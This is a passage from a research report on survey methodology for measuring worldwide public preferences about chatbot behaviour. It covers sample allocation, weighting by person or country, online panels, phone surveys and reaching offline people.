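Differences between the rules can shrink when a statistical model compensates for small samples. Keto and Pahkinen tested seven rules on a Finnish register of 9,815 flats for sale in 14 districts. They repeatedly drew samples of 112 flats and estimated total prices with a model that used floor area and shared information across districts. The typical error for all districts combined was between 5.9% and 6.6% under every rule. For single districts, the average error was about 16.5% under both equal and proportional allocation and 17.6% under Bankier's rule.

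Their own rule did best, at 15.7%, even though it sampled no flats in the two smallest districts. Floor area is a good guide to the price of a flat, but nobody has an equally good guide to what people in an unsampled country want from a chatbot. An organiser who relied on a model for that country also couldn't say that anyone had asked the people there.

### Does the square-root rule minimise the largest error?

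Hadfield offers a variant of the Global Representativeness Index that scores samples against square-root shares instead of population shares. According to the paper, these shares minimise the largest relative error in any group if the variance within each group is proportional to the group's size. The paper gives no proof, and its assumption about variance leads to a different rule.

The relative error of a country's average is S ÷ √n_c, divided by the average. The organiser minimises the largest of these errors by making them all equal. When the averages are similar, this means proportional allocation if S² is proportional to q, because q ÷ n_c must then be the same everywhere, and equal allocation if S² is the same everywhere. In the four-country example, the largest margin is 7.2 points under the square-root rule and 4.4 points under equal allocation.

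The assumption does yield the square-root rule if the goal is instead to minimise the sum of the squared errors. That sum is proportional to the sum of q ÷ n_c, which is smallest when n_c is proportional to √q.

The assumption is also implausible for opinions. It implies that answers in the country of 1,400 million have 28 times the variance of answers in the country of 50 million. The variance of a yes-or-no answer can't exceed 0.25, so more than 99% of people in the smaller country would have to give the same answer. The square-root rule is still reasonable, but the organiser has to defend it as a compromise.

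### Persons, countries or cultures

So far the aim has been precision. The organiser also has to decide how much each person's answers should count, and can't settle that with statistics.

The argument for counting people equally is that a chatbot's rules affect individuals, and a person in India has as much at stake as a person in Malta. Hadfield takes this position by default but accepts that an AI governance survey might reasonably weight countries by regulatory influence or AI capability. Such weights would give more say to the countries that already have the most say over AI.

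Giving countries an equal voice has a precedent in the United Nations General Assembly, where Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India. Countries also matter because governments make the laws that AI developers have to follow, and a developer may want to set different defaults in different countries. A sample proportional to population can include few or no people from small countries. Even a country of 50 million has only about 0.6% of the world's population, so it would get about 12 of 2,000 interviews.

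Welzel's *Nationology* (2021) gives a scientific reason for treating countries as units. Individuals within a country differ a great deal, but when Welzel and three co-authors averaged people's answers by town or region, most of the remaining variation lay between nations. Ethnic, language and religious groups explained little more. This result is compatible with the low values of ρ above, because averaging removes the differences between neighbours. It supports comparing national averages, but it doesn't show that a national average represents the individuals in that country, most of whom differ from it.

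Counting countries equally also favours regions that are divided into many countries. Europe, the United States, Canada and Australia have about 16% of the world's people. Saucier and colleagues tried to avoid favouring the West, but a third of the countries in their study were still from these places, even after they dropped three small samples.

Giving cultures an equal voice would correct some of this. The Kurds, some 30 million people or more, live mainly in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria and have no state. If each country has an equal voice, they have none of their own, while Luxembourg does. But someone has to draw up the list of cultures. A list by language would give Papua New Guinea, with more than 800 languages, far more places than China. A list of seven broad zones, which Palikot, Haas and Kryś used for one analysis, groups very different peoples together. The choice of boundaries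 determines much of the result, and people may not accept the culture they are assigned to.

The European Parliament allocates seats in a way that falls between equal numbers for each country and numbers proportional to population. It has 720 seats, and under the EU treaties no member state may have fewer than 6 or more than 96. Larger countries get more seats, but fewer per person. Germany has one for about 870,000 people and Malta has one for about 94,000, so a Maltese resident counts roughly nine times as much as a German one. Governments negotiated this arrangement to keep small states in a union with large ones, and it carries authority because the member states agreed to it. No such agreement exists for a survey about AI.

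The British scientist Lionel Penrose gave a mathematical argument for square roots in 1946. He imagined a council in which each country casts its votes as a block, following the majority of its citizens. A citizen's vote changes the national result only if the other votes are tied. If N citizens vote independently, as if by tossing coins, the chance of that is about √(2 ÷ (π × N)), or about 1 in 47,000 in the country of 1,400 million and 1 in 8,900 in the country of 50 million. To give citizens equal influence, the larger country should have about 5.3 times as much power in the council as the smaller one, the ratio of the square roots of their populations. Poland argued unsuccessfully for such a rule in the EU's treaty negotiations in 2007.

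Penrose's argument is about voting in councils, so it doesn't justify a square-root sample for a survey average. Respondents don't vote in national blocks, and each answer moves the average whether or not the country is evenly split. Weighting by population already gives everyone the same influence. The coin-toss assumption is weak even for councils. The political scientists Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi showed in 2004 that it doesn't fit real elections, because voters in the same country respond to the same events.

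### Allocating one way and weighting another

The organiser can set the allocation of interviews and the weights separately. The allocation determines how precisely the survey measures each country, and the weights determine how much each country counts in the final figure. For example, a country can have a quarter of the interviews and 2.5% of the weight.

In the four-country example, suppose that the share of people who prefer the more cautious of two chatbot answers is 40% in the largest country, 60% in the second largest, 70% in the third and 80% in the smallest. Support for the cautious answer is 47.5% if countries are weighted by population and 62.5% if they count equally. An organiser who used the square-root allocation and forgot to weight the answers would report 54%. From the same interviews, the cautious answer loses when countries are weighted by population and wins in the other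 two calculations.

An organiser can easily change the weights after the interviews, but not the allocation. If readers are likely to disagree about how much each country should count, the organiser should therefore choose an allocation that works under several weightings. Proportional allocation works poorly if countries are to count equally, because each of the 50 people in the smallest country then gets a weight of 10, and the effective sample size falls to 560.

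The half-and-half mix gives the same effective size for the average over people and the average over countries, 1,616 in the example. This holds for any set of countries, as long as opinion is about equally divided in each. If u is an equal share for each country, the two design effects differ by the sum of (q² − u²) ÷ ((q + u) ÷ 2). That simplifies to twice the sum of q − u, which is zero because both sets of shares add up to 1.

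The average over people is the natural headline figure for rules that apply to everyone who uses a general-purpose chatbot, with national figures beside it wherever the samples are large enough. The organiser should publish the weights before the interviews begin. Otherwise, someone who has seen both 47.5% and 62.5% can pick the weighting principle that gives the result they prefer.

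## Recruiting through online panels in lower-income countries

An organiser who has set aside 80 of 1,000 interviews for Nigeria can fill them most quickly by buying them from an online panel. Several companies now run panels across Africa, Asia and Latin America. Panel members tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than other adults, and in some countries the gap is so wide that the panel resembles a small professional class.

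### How people become panel members

Sagaci Research's *Access our online panel in 34 countries across Africa* lists the ways the company finds members: advertising, social-media influencers, referrals, direct sign-ups and "ambassadors" who recruit offline. People join through a phone app with a Google or Android account, fill in a profile, and can then answer surveys every day.

Each step favours some people over others. An advertisement reaches only people who use the site that carries it. Members refer their friends, who tend to resemble them. An app excludes people with basic phones, and the price of mobile data discourages others. Sagaci also scores members on the quality of their answers and offers new surveys to high scorers first, which may favour people who read easily and have done many surveys.

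Platforms built for computers reach even fewer people. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* warns that Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, mainly recruit computer users. In some countries fewer than 10% of people have access to a computer, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Helping Scientists Take Their Research Global*. Its author has a commercial interest in the subject, having founded Besample, which recruits research participants in 42 countries.

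The founder also says that payment methods limit who joins. PayPal is almost unknown in many countries, and someone who earns $1 to $3 from a survey may have to visit a bank to justify the transfer. Besample offers more than 45 payment methods. A supplier that offers only PayPal will mostly recruit people who already do business online.

A study's language also affects who takes part. In countries where few people read English, those who do have often been to good schools. Some of Besample's Turkish members refused studies in English because they found the lack of a translation disrespectful, and people in Kazakhstan dropped out when they saw a consent form in dense legal English.

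Toloka, a platform that pays people around the world to label data for AI, surveyed 10,000 of its workers for *Diversity and opportunity in the crowd* (2023). About 55% were in their twenties, 1% were over 60, and 62% were men. Nearly half had a bachelor's or master's degree, and only about 3% spoke no English. The sample was less clearly skewed toward cities, since a fifth lived in towns of fewer than 10,000 people.

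### How far the samples differ from the population

*Recruiting Research Participants across the World* (Neundorf and Ozturk, 2025) compares three samples from Uganda. Neundorf and Ozturk recruited the first through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in 2023. Two other researchers bought the second in January 2025 from TGM Research, which runs paid panels in more than 85 countries. The third comes from Afrobarometer's face-to-face survey.

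| | Social-media advertisements | TGM panel | Afrobarometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| University degree | 51% | 33% | 3% |
| Women | 34% | 52% | 48% |
| Aged 18–35 | 81% | 66% | 54% |
| Aged 55 or over | 2% | 6% | 15% |
| Respondents | 1,650 | 609 | 3,393 |
| Cost per respondent | $0.33 | $7.90 | Not given |

The commercial panel's gender split was close to Afrobarometer's, but its share of graduates was about eleven times as high. A buyer who checked only gender would have missed this difference.

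The Ugandan advertisements were part of a study in 33 countries, which more than 65,000 people completed. Although Neundorf and Ozturk gave priority to people with less education, graduates' share of the sample exceeded their share of the population by 41 percentage points in Kenya, 48 in Nigeria, 49 in India and 61 in Pakistan. In Mexico the gap was only 5 points.

Facebook's reach explains part of the difference, since Facebook covered 22% of the population in Nigeria and 85% in Mexico. But it covered 87% in Malaysia and 88% in the Philippines, where graduates were overrepresented by 44 and 34 points. This may be due to language. Apart from Turkey, Neundorf and Ozturk chose countries for having English or Spanish as an official language, so Malaysians and Filipinos presumably answered in English, while most Mexicans could answer in their first language.

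Such uneven skews can make countries appear to differ when they don't. Suppose that graduates everywhere are 20 percentage points more likely than other people to prefer the more cautious of two chatbot answers. The surplus of graduates would raise support for that answer by almost 10 points in Nigeria and by one point in Mexico. Even if support were equal in both populations, the organiser would report a gap of nearly 9 points.

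In *Can Remote Survey Methods Yield Nationally Representative Samples in LMICs?*, Collins, Contreras and colleagues (2024) compared 31 samples from nine lower- and middle-income countries with large official household surveys. The online samples came from a Covid-19 survey that Facebook ran with university researchers from 2020 to 2022. Facebook invited random samples of its users, a more careful method than letting people sign up to a panel. Still, the share of people with a post-secondary qualification was on average 50 percentage points higher in the online samples than in the population.

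People with no more than basic schooling were a majority in all the African countries studied and in the Philippines, but never made up more than 5% of a Facebook sample. Women were 20% of respondents in Nigeria and 14% in Burkina Faso. Collins and colleagues could measure the urban skew of the Facebook samples only in Kenya and Burkina Faso, where residents of large cities were overrepresented by an average of 29 percentage points. The official surveys used for comparison were two to five years older than the samples, but that is too short a time for education levels to change by 50 points.

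### The quality of the answers

An organiser might also worry that people on these newer platforms answer carelessly. *From WEIRD to GREAT?* compared Toloka and Besample with four platforms that recruit mainly in Western countries: MTurk, Prolific, CloudResearch and Connect. The comparison covered attention, compliance, honesty, reliability, familiarity with research tasks, and whether known findings replicated.

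Participants on the two global platforms failed more attention checks than those on Prolific, CloudResearch and Connect, but no more than those on MTurk. Attention checks test whether someone is reading carefully, for example by telling them to choose a particular option. On the other measures, participants on the global platforms did about as well as those on the first three Western platforms or somewhat worse, and better than those on MTurk.

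Most of the failures came from people with relatively weak English, and many who failed still gave valid answers elsewhere. Besample's founder co-wrote the study, so some caution is warranted, but the result is plausible because a person can misread an instruction in a second language and still know which of two replies they prefer.

Removing everyone who fails a check can therefore make the skew worse. Suppose half of a sample reads English fluently, and 10% of that half fail a check while 30% of the other half do. Dropping everyone who failed reduces the share of weaker readers from 50% to 44%. The organiser can avoid some of this skew by writing the checks in each participant's own language and looking for contradictory answers.

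Duplicate detection has a similar problem. Researchers often discard responses that share an internet address, assuming one person has answered several times. According to the Behavioral Scientist article, mobile operators in parts of Africa and Asia can assign one address to hundreds or thousands of phones, so this rule removes genuine participants who go online by phone.

### Quotas, more suppliers and targeted advertisements

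If the only quotas are for age and gender, a supplier can fill every Ugandan place with graduates from Kampala. The organiser should add quotas for education and for urban or rural residence, and combine the two so that city dwellers don't take all the places for people with little schooling. Before signing a contract, the organiser should ask how many active members fit each combination, because a supplier with 12 rural members who left school early can't fill 40 places for that group.

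Suppliers often propose relaxing a quota that fills slowly. This completes the sample on time but adds more people from groups that are already overrepresented. The organiser could instead leave the places empty and report the shortfall, or fill them by another method.

Using several suppliers can help, because panels that recruit in different ways attract different people. The polling firm Morning Consult draws on roughly 55 panel providers, according to *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting* (2024). These providers recruit through thousands of websites, apps, social networks and email lists. But all of their panels miss people who never go online, and the same person may belong to several.

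If the organiser records which supplier provided each interview, it can compare less-educated respondents across suppliers. Large differences in their answers would suggest that something other than education affects who joins each panel, which weighting by education would not correct.

Researchers can aim advertisements at missing groups, as Neundorf and Ozturk tried to do in Burkina Faso in late 2024. They divided adults into 12 groups by age, gender and whether they lived in the capital region, and took the target for each group from Afrobarometer. They ran a separate Facebook advertisement for each group and stopped it when the group reached its target.

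After a month, they had recruited 191% of their target in the capital region and 46% elsewhere. Among women aged 36 and over outside the capital region, they reached only 10% of the target. Burkina Faso is a hard case because Facebook could reach only 24% of the population, but organisers need targeted advertisements most in such places. Neundorf and Ozturk also report that Meta, Facebook's owner, is moving away from detailed targeting and that its spam detection can get researchers' accounts banned.

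### What weighting can repair

Of these remedies, only weighting can still be used after recruitment ends. Suppose 10% of a country's adults have higher education, but 60% of an online sample of 1,000 do. Each of the 600 graduates gets a weight of 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.17, and each of the 400 non-graduates gets 0.90 ÷ 0.40, or 2.25, so a non-graduate counts 13.5 times as much as a graduate.

The formula used earlier for countries gives a design effect of 0.10² ÷ 0.60 + 0.90² ÷ 0.40, or about 2.04. The 1,000 interviews are therefore about as precise as 490 from a simple random sample, and the margin of error rises from 3.1 to 4.4 points. That loss of precision would be reasonable for a correct result, but the weights make the result correct only if the 400 less-educated members think like other less-educated adults.

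Less-educated panel members may not answer as other less-educated adults would, since they own smartphones, read well enough to take surveys and chose to join a panel. Suppose that graduates make up 10% of adults but 60% of the sample, and that 40% of graduates prefer the cautious answer, compared with 60% of the panel's less-educated members and 70% of other less-educated adults. The panel is tiny compared with the population, so the true figure is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 70%, or 67%. The unweighted sample gives 48%, and weighting it by education gives 58%.

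Weighting has removed more than half of the error, but 9 points remain. The organiser would publish 58% with a margin of 4.4 points, and the true figure lies well outside that range. A quota that made 90% of the sample less educated would avoid the loss of precision from weighting, but the same error would remain if the supplier filled the quota with the same kind of people.

Collins and colleagues found that weighting left large errors in the Facebook samples. It reduced the excess of highly educated people only from 50 to 47 percentage points. Outside the United States, Facebook weighted mainly by age, gender and region, so its weights were unlikely to correct for education. But even after weighting for gender, the share of women was 12 points too low in Nigeria and 21 points too low in Burkina Faso. This may be partly because Facebook capped the largest weights.

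The same researchers also examined surveys that dialled random phone numbers. Most of these surveys had weights for education, and the weights removed the excess of highly educated people entirely. But the excess of people who had a job before the pandemic, which was not part of the weighting, fell only from 8 points to 7.

An organiser can run this test on its own panel by asking one or two questions from a recent household survey, such as whether the home has electricity, without using the answers to calculate the weights. If 95% of the panel's less-educated members have electricity, compared with 50% of less-educated adults in the household survey, the organiser has good reason to distrust the panel's weighted answers about chatbots too.

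### What "nationally representative" means

When online suppliers call a sample nationally representative, they usually mean that quotas or weights match it to official figures on a few characteristics, often age, gender and region. The sample may not be randomly selected, and it may not be matched on education. Sagaci, for example, advertises a "nationally representative sample" that covers income and urban or rural residence, drawn from people with a Google or Android account.

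A headline can present the views of a narrow sample as those of a whole country, as in the polling firm Ipsos' *71% Indians Say AI's Societal Benefits Outweigh Environmental Costs* (2026). In that article, 82% of respondents said they understood what AI is. The chief executive of Ipsos India acknowledges at the end that the views come from people who are more urban and of a higher social class. The company's India report, Ipsos (2026), describes the sample more exactly, as 1,000 online interviews with people in "NCCS A", the top group in a system that classifies Indian households by education and the durable goods they own.

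Poushter and colleagues interviewed Indians face to face a year earlier and found that fewer than half had heard even a little about AI. Only 14% had heard a lot, according to BOOM's *India Ranks Lowest in Global Awareness of AI, Pew Survey Finds*. Neither the difference in question wording nor a year of growth is likely to explain such a large gap.

In a standard note reprinted in SME Channels' *The New Nerve Centre of Hope*, Ipsos advises readers to treat its samples in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and several other countries as the more "connected" part of the population. Ipsos also says it weights the samples to reflect the adult population in the latest census. Both statements can be true, because a sample can match the census on age and gender even if everyone in it lives in a town.

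Other organisations describe their samples as representing a narrower population. In the scam survey, the targets and weights for Mexico and South Africa matched adults who use the internet, because fewer than 80% of people there were online. Open Society Foundations looked for countries where it could get a "nationally or urban center representative sample", a phrase that covers two very different populations, the whole country and its urban centres.

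*China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (S&P Global Market Intelligence, 2026) reports that 86% of the "online adults" surveyed in India had used AI tools. That label is more accurate than "Indians", but it may still be too broad. Microsoft estimated that 17.6% of working-age Indians used AI in the first quarter of 2026. Both figures could be right only if about a fifth of Indians were online, but Facebook alone can reach about 40% of the population, according to Neundorf and Ozturk. Part of the gap arises because S&P asked about a whole year and Microsoft counted one quarter, but the survey probably also attracted keener users than the average person online.

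A reader who sees "nationally representative" should ask the supplier for the following:

- The population that the quotas and weights describe: all adults, internet users or city residents.
- The make-up of the sample before weighting, by education, age, gender and urban or rural residence, beside official figures.
- The characteristics used in the quotas and weights, the largest weight and the effective sample size.
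- The sources of the members, the languages and devices they could use, and how they were paid.
- The number of people removed by quality checks, by education and language.

The unweighted make-up of the sample is the most useful of these. Collins and colleagues recommend that researchers present it before any findings, because readers can learn more from it than from an adjustment they can't see.

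### When a panel is good enough

Few other methods can match the reach and speed of online panels. For *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* (Mede, Cologna and colleagues, 2025), a network of 241 researchers surveyed 71,922 people online in 37 languages in about ten months, using quotas and weights. Those 68 countries hold 79% of the world's population. Online surveys can also continue where sending interviewers would be dangerous, as in parts of Burkina Faso.

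A screen also lets participants compare several long chatbot replies side by side, which is hard to do by phone. At TGM's Ugandan price, 1,000 interviews would cost $7,900, so an AI developer could afford to test its questions on a panel before paying for a more representative survey.

A panel also suits some target populations better than others. People in Nigeria who already use AI, for example, are online and probably better educated than average. If the developer wants to hear from these users, the panel may still contain the wrong mix of them, but it doesn't have to represent farmers who have never gone online.

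Experiments are the best use of a skewed sample. Suppose a developer shows half the participants, chosen at random, a medical answer with sources and the other half the same answer without them. Both halves contain about the same surplus of graduates, so any difference in trust comes from the sources or from chance. Neundorf and Ozturk have published experiments in leading political science journals using participants recruited through advertisements, although they consider the method unsuitable for estimating how views are distributed in a population.

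Even a sound experiment's results may not apply to everyone. Sources might raise trust by 15 points among graduates but by 3 points among non-graduates who find them hard to read. The average effect would then be about 10 points in a sample with 60% graduates, but about 4 points in a population with 10%. The developer should therefore recruit enough less-educated participants to measure the effect among them separately, though the result will still apply only to people the panel can reach.

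## Reaching people who do not use the internet

An online panel, however well balanced, excludes everyone who is offline. The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet and 2 billion do not (ITU, 2026).

### Who is offline

National income makes the biggest difference to how many people are online. In high-income countries 93% of people are, compared with 32% in low-income countries. A year earlier ITU put the low-income figure at 23%, but it revises its estimates as new data come in, so part of the rise may reflect revised estimates rather than more people going online.

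The other gaps are smaller. Worldwide, 79% of men and 74% of women use the internet, as do 82% of people in cities and 63% in rural areas. 86% of people aged 15 to 24 use it, compared with 74% of everyone else.

Most people who are offline live within range of a mobile network. Networks of 3G or better reach 97% of the world's population, so lack of coverage can explain at most 3 percentage points of the 24% who are offline. Price explains some of the rest. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income, three times the usual affordability target.

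Phone surveys can reach many people whom online panels can't, because more people own a mobile phone than use the internet. Worldwide, 84% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone. In low-income countries, only 57% do, which leaves about four in ten without a phone of their own.

### How much their absence changes a result

The true average for a population combines the averages of its online and offline members. An online survey that reaches a perfect cross-section of internet users is therefore off by

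coverage error = offline share × (online average − offline average)

If 60% of online people and 45% of offline people prefer the more cautious of two chatbot answers, the difference is 15 points. Worldwide the error is 0.24 × 15, or 3.6 points, which is more than the 3.1-point margin for a random sample of 1,000. In a typical low-income country it is 0.68 × 15, or 10.2 points, and in a high-income country about 1 point. The online survey would report 60% everywhere, although the true figures would be 59% in the rich country and 50% in the poor one. (ITU's shares include children, so the figures for adults would differ somewhat.)

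The difference between online and offline people depends on the question. In *Internet Coverage Bias in Web Surveys in Europe*, Gaia, Sala and Respi (2025) measured it with face-to-face interviews from 28 European countries between 2010 and 2019. Leaving out offline people distorted the results most for age, education and life satisfaction, and hardly at all for some other characteristics. An organiser can do the same with any household survey that records internet use, to get a rough idea of the error before paying for any offline interviews.

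In rich countries, leaving out people who are offline often causes only a small error. When Pew Research Center removed offline Americans from its results in 2015, only nine of 406 survey items moved by 5 points or more, and over two-thirds moved by 1 point or not at all. A later American study, which Gaia and colleagues cite, compared online and offline people on 542 measures. On 122 of them, one group's figure was at least double the other's, and leaving out offline people changed more than 100 estimates by at least 5%. That probably means 5% of the estimate, not 5 points, so the change can amount to only 1 point. For example, if 20% of online people and 10% of offline people give an answer, and a tenth of the population is offline, the online figure is 20% and the true one is 19%.

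Neither result is very reassuring for a country where two-thirds of people are offline. The error may not shrink steadily as access spreads, because the people who remain offline may differ more and more from everyone else.

The gap is widest on questions about using AI. The Collective Intelligence Project reports from its Global Dialogues that 67% of people use AI for emotional support at least monthly. If its panel mirrored everyone online and offline people didn't use AI, the share would be 0.76 × 67%, or about 51%, worldwide and about 21% in a typical low-income country. The panel doesn't mirror everyone online (see earlier sections), so even 51% is probably too high.

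### Calls, texts and visits compared

*In Search of the Optimal Mode for Mobile Phone Surveys* (Lau, Cronberg and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways of surveying Nigerians by mobile phone with a large official household survey from 2013. In 2016, interviewers called random mobile numbers. In 2017, the researchers contacted other random numbers either by automated call, in which people listen to recorded questions and press keys to answer, or by a series of text messages.

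| | Household visits | Interviewer calls | Automated calls | Text messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 99% | 15% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Numbers tried per completed survey | – | 10 | 53 | 668 |
| Cost of 3,000 surveys, relative to interviewer calls | Not given | 100% | 43% | 24% |
| Women | 53% | 33% | 28% | 36% |
| No schooling | 39% | 5% | 8% | 3% |
| Living in a village | 57% | 19% | 24% | 21% |
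| Aged 50 to 64 | 17% | 7% | 2% | 3% |

All three phone methods missed mostly the same people: women, older people, villagers and those who never went to school. Some have no phone, and others switch theirs on only when they need it because they have no reliable electricity. The phone samples differed far more from the household survey than from one another on schooling, village residence and older age.

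The cost comparison overstates the savings from automation, because the interviewers asked 86 questions and the automated surveys had only 12. Lau and colleagues also cite surveys that questioned the same people in Peru and Honduras every month, where each interview cost $25 with an interviewer, $17 by automated call and $8 by text message.

Automated calls don't require reading, but in Nigeria 81% of the people who completed one said they read very well, compared with 85% of those who answered by text. Pariyo, Meghani and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of the Data Collection Method on Mobile Phone Survey Participation*, report that automated calls had lower response rates than interviewer calls in both Bangladesh (0.8% versus 5.4%) and Tanzania (1.1% versus 8.6%). In Bangladesh, women made up 13% of those who answered the automated calls and 37% of those who spoke to an interviewer.

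These rates look worse than they are because Pariyo and colleagues counted random numbers that never connected as failures. Counting only the numbers likely to be in use would raise the Bangladeshi interviewers' rate to about 28%. Response rates also vary by country. *Under‐Five Mortality in Humanitarian Emergencies* (2026) reports a 45% response rate to random dialling among women in Burkina Faso. *Mobile Phone Surveys for Collecting Population-Level Estimates in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* lists automated surveys with rates from 8% in Zimbabwe to 31% in Afghanistan.

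Lau and colleagues could check one answer against an official count. About 32% of Nigerian adults voted in the 2015 presidential election, but 59% of those who answered by text and 68% of those who answered recorded questions said they had. Part of the gap is probably due to people claiming to have voted when they hadn't, rather than to the sample. Weighting by age, gender, education and village residence changed the text figure to 60% and the recorded figure to 72%. The weights therefore brought neither figure closer to the official count, and they cut the effective sample size to between a quarter and a third of the actual one.

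### Getting more out of the phone

Random dialling works better where nearly everyone has a phone. *Population Health Surveillance Using Mobile Phone Surveys in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* reports that in Dhaka, where mobile penetration was above 87%, a phone sample resembled the census with little adjustment. *Survey research with a random digit dial national mobile phone sample*, a study in Ghana, cites evidence from four African countries that phone survey results get closer to household survey results as phone ownership rises. Gallup's 80% threshold for phone surveys follows a similar logic.

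Calling people whom interviewers have already met gets a much better response. *Representativeness of individual-level data in COVID-19 phone surveys* (Brubaker, Kilic and Wollburg, 2021) examines surveys in Ethiopia, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda that used phone numbers collected during earlier household visits. Between 60% and 93% of the households called gave an interview.

The person who answered the phone survey was usually the head of the household. Household heads made up 33% to 39% of adults in the four countries but 74% to 83% of respondents. In Uganda, only 6% of respondents were aged 15 to 24, compared with 38% of adults, whereas random dialling in Nigeria reached too many young people. Reweighting brought the results closer to the population, but most differences remained statistically significant. Brubaker and colleagues recommend choosing an adult at random within each household.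 An AI developer would also need whoever holds the phone numbers, often a national statistics office, to cooperate and the people on the list to consent.

Researchers have also found cheaper improvements:

- A text message sent in advance makes people more likely to complete a phone interview, according to early results from four countries in *Messaging to Improve Response Rates*.
- An automated call can screen random numbers and ask which language a person prefers, so that interviewers spend less time on dead lines. *Can mobile phone surveys accurately measure the coverage of maternal healthcare services?* describes this design in Mozambique.
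- Quotas can include rural residence. In Malawi, researchers set such quotas from the census and tried automated calls as a way to find more villagers, as described in *Interactive voice response surveys as a method for increasing the representativeness*.

### Going to people's homes

Household visits are the only one of these methods that doesn't require a phone. They are also slow and expensive, and grouping the interviews in villages to save on travel makes the estimates less precise (covered in the earlier section on survey programmes). Interviewers may not be able to enter areas with fighting or severe crime. Gallup's median response rate in eastern Africa, 72%, is a more realistic guide for an AI developer than the 99% of Nigeria's official survey, which a government agency ran and in which one person could answer for the whole household.

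An organiser can limit visits to people who don't have a phone. If every internet user owns a phone, a sample of 100 people in proportion to the population of a typical low-income country would include about 32 internet users, 25 people who have a phone but aren't online, and 43 people without a phone. The organiser could recruit the internet users from an online panel, call the people who only have a phone, and send interviewers to the rest.

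Mixing survey methods can make groups harder to compare, because people may answer differently by phone than online. If internet users choose the cautious answer 15 percentage points more often than people who are offline, part of that gap could come from the method. Researchers can measure how much by also interviewing some internet users by phone.

### Local hosts

An organiser can help offline people get online instead of taking a survey to them. The Global Assembly of 2021 did this with 100 people from around the world, who met on video calls to discuss the climate crisis. An algorithm chose 100 points on the map, with more populous areas more likely to be picked. A community organisation near each point then recruited four to six people living within 200 kilometres. From this pool of 675, a second lottery chose one person per point so that the group matched the world's population on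 gender, age, education and attitudes to climate change.

The host's job continued during the assembly. *Terms of Reference for Community Hosts* asked each host to support one participant for 80 hours, provide a device and a broadband connection where needed, and record materials in a familiar dialect for anyone who couldn't read. The method reached people whom online panels usually miss. About a third of the members had never attended school or had left before the age of 12.

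*The Core Assembly*, the Global Assembly organisers' account, says that hosts mostly recruited in the street and door to door, to avoid favouring people with mobile phones or formal addresses. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) reports that lockdowns ruled out door-knocking in many places, and that one Latin American host thought it too dangerous to approach strangers. Some hosts turned to friends, colleagues or relatives of acquaintances, although the rules required at least two degrees of separation. The final group matched its demographic targets, but people with links to local organisations had a better chance of being included. No response rate exists for this kind of recruitment.

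To get connected, some members borrowed generators or travelled at night to places with electricity, and still dropped out of calls. Nearly two-thirds of all members needed a translator. Some translators reduced long stories to a sentence, and one member from South Asia noticed a translator replacing a woman's opinion with his own.

Each member received $600, or $60,000 for the whole group. The planned hosting totalled 8,000 hours, not counting equipment and translation. That is too much for a survey of thousands, but it could be worthwhile for a small group that has to compare long chatbot replies or discuss a rule over several weeks. A later assembly on food and climate, with 105 members, also used local hosts, according to Global Assemblies.

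### The UNDP survey

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has already surveyed the public about AI by phone in 19 countries, for its *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development*. The survey also covered Germany and the United States, where respondents came from probability-based panels and answered on the web. UNDP and the polling company GeoPoll surveyed about 1,000 people in each country, or 21,214 in all, in 36 languages between November 2024 and January 2025.

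The list includes China, Nigeria and the three other large countries missing from the main preference datasets, as well as small countries that surveys often skip, such as Comoros and Fiji. This coverage is evidence for AI developers that worldwide phone interviews can be practical.

UNDP calls the data nationally representative and says the sample reaches 63% of the world's population, which is the share living in the 21 countries surveyed. The survey could not include anyone without access to a phone, and the Nigerian comparison suggests that it also had trouble reaching villagers and people with little schooling. In some countries, interviewers combined random dialling with quotas for age, gender and education, which should have helped. UNDP's methodology note gives no response rates, so readers can't tell how hard those quotas were to fill.

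### Asking about AI when people have never used it

People who have never seen a chatbot need different survey questions. The simplest approach is to describe AI in a sentence or two and then ask for an opinion, as Pew did in its 25-country survey. When that description is all a respondent knows about AI, small changes to it can have large effects on the answers. An organiser can measure these effects by reading the same description to everyone but telling a random half of the respondents that the program sometimes makes mistakes. If 65% of that half want the program to be cautious, compared with 50% of the others, the answers depend partly on the description.

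Scenarios need less explanation because they start from something familiar. The interviewer might describe a woman who feels better and wants to stop taking her blood-pressure tablets. One adviser tells her to see a nurse first, and another explains the risks and leaves the decision to her. The interviewer then asks which adviser is better. A random half of respondents could be told that the advisers are people, and the other half that they are computer programs that answer by phone. If the two halves answer alike, people seem to apply their ordinary ideas about good advice to the programs, at least in this case.

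An interviewer can also demonstrate a chatbot by voice. A 50-word reply takes about 20 seconds to play, so a respondent can hear two on an ordinary call and choose the better one. The order should be random, since listeners tend to favour whatever they heard last. Recordings ensure that everyone hears the same delivery. *Automated and Interviewer-Administered Mobile Phone Surveys in Burkina Faso* describes a survey in which a live interviewer introduced the call and a recording asked the questions.

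Text messages are of little use here. According to GeoPoll's *CATI and SMS in Sub Saharan Africa*, a question and all its answer options have to fit into 160 characters. Phone calls can handle more demanding material. In *Measuring childhood mortality through mobile phone interviews in Mozambique*, more than 18,000 women took part in phone interviews that covered their full pregnancy histories.

On a home visit, people can use a tablet to ask a real chatbot their own questions. This is the most realistic demonstration, and it shows how well the system handles the local language. But each person hears different replies, so their survey answers are harder to compare.

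### Opinions formed on the spot

People often answer questions they have never thought about. In an experiment that George Bishop and colleagues published in 1980, about a third of respondents in the Cincinnati area gave an opinion on the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which didn't exist. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. An AI survey should also ask this first and report how many people say they have no opinion.

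The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many survey answers are little better than coin tosses, because Americans who answered the same question again two years later often changed sides for no apparent reason. An organiser can apply his idea by calling some respondents back after a week or two. If a share s of them hold a stable view and the rest choose at random between two options, then

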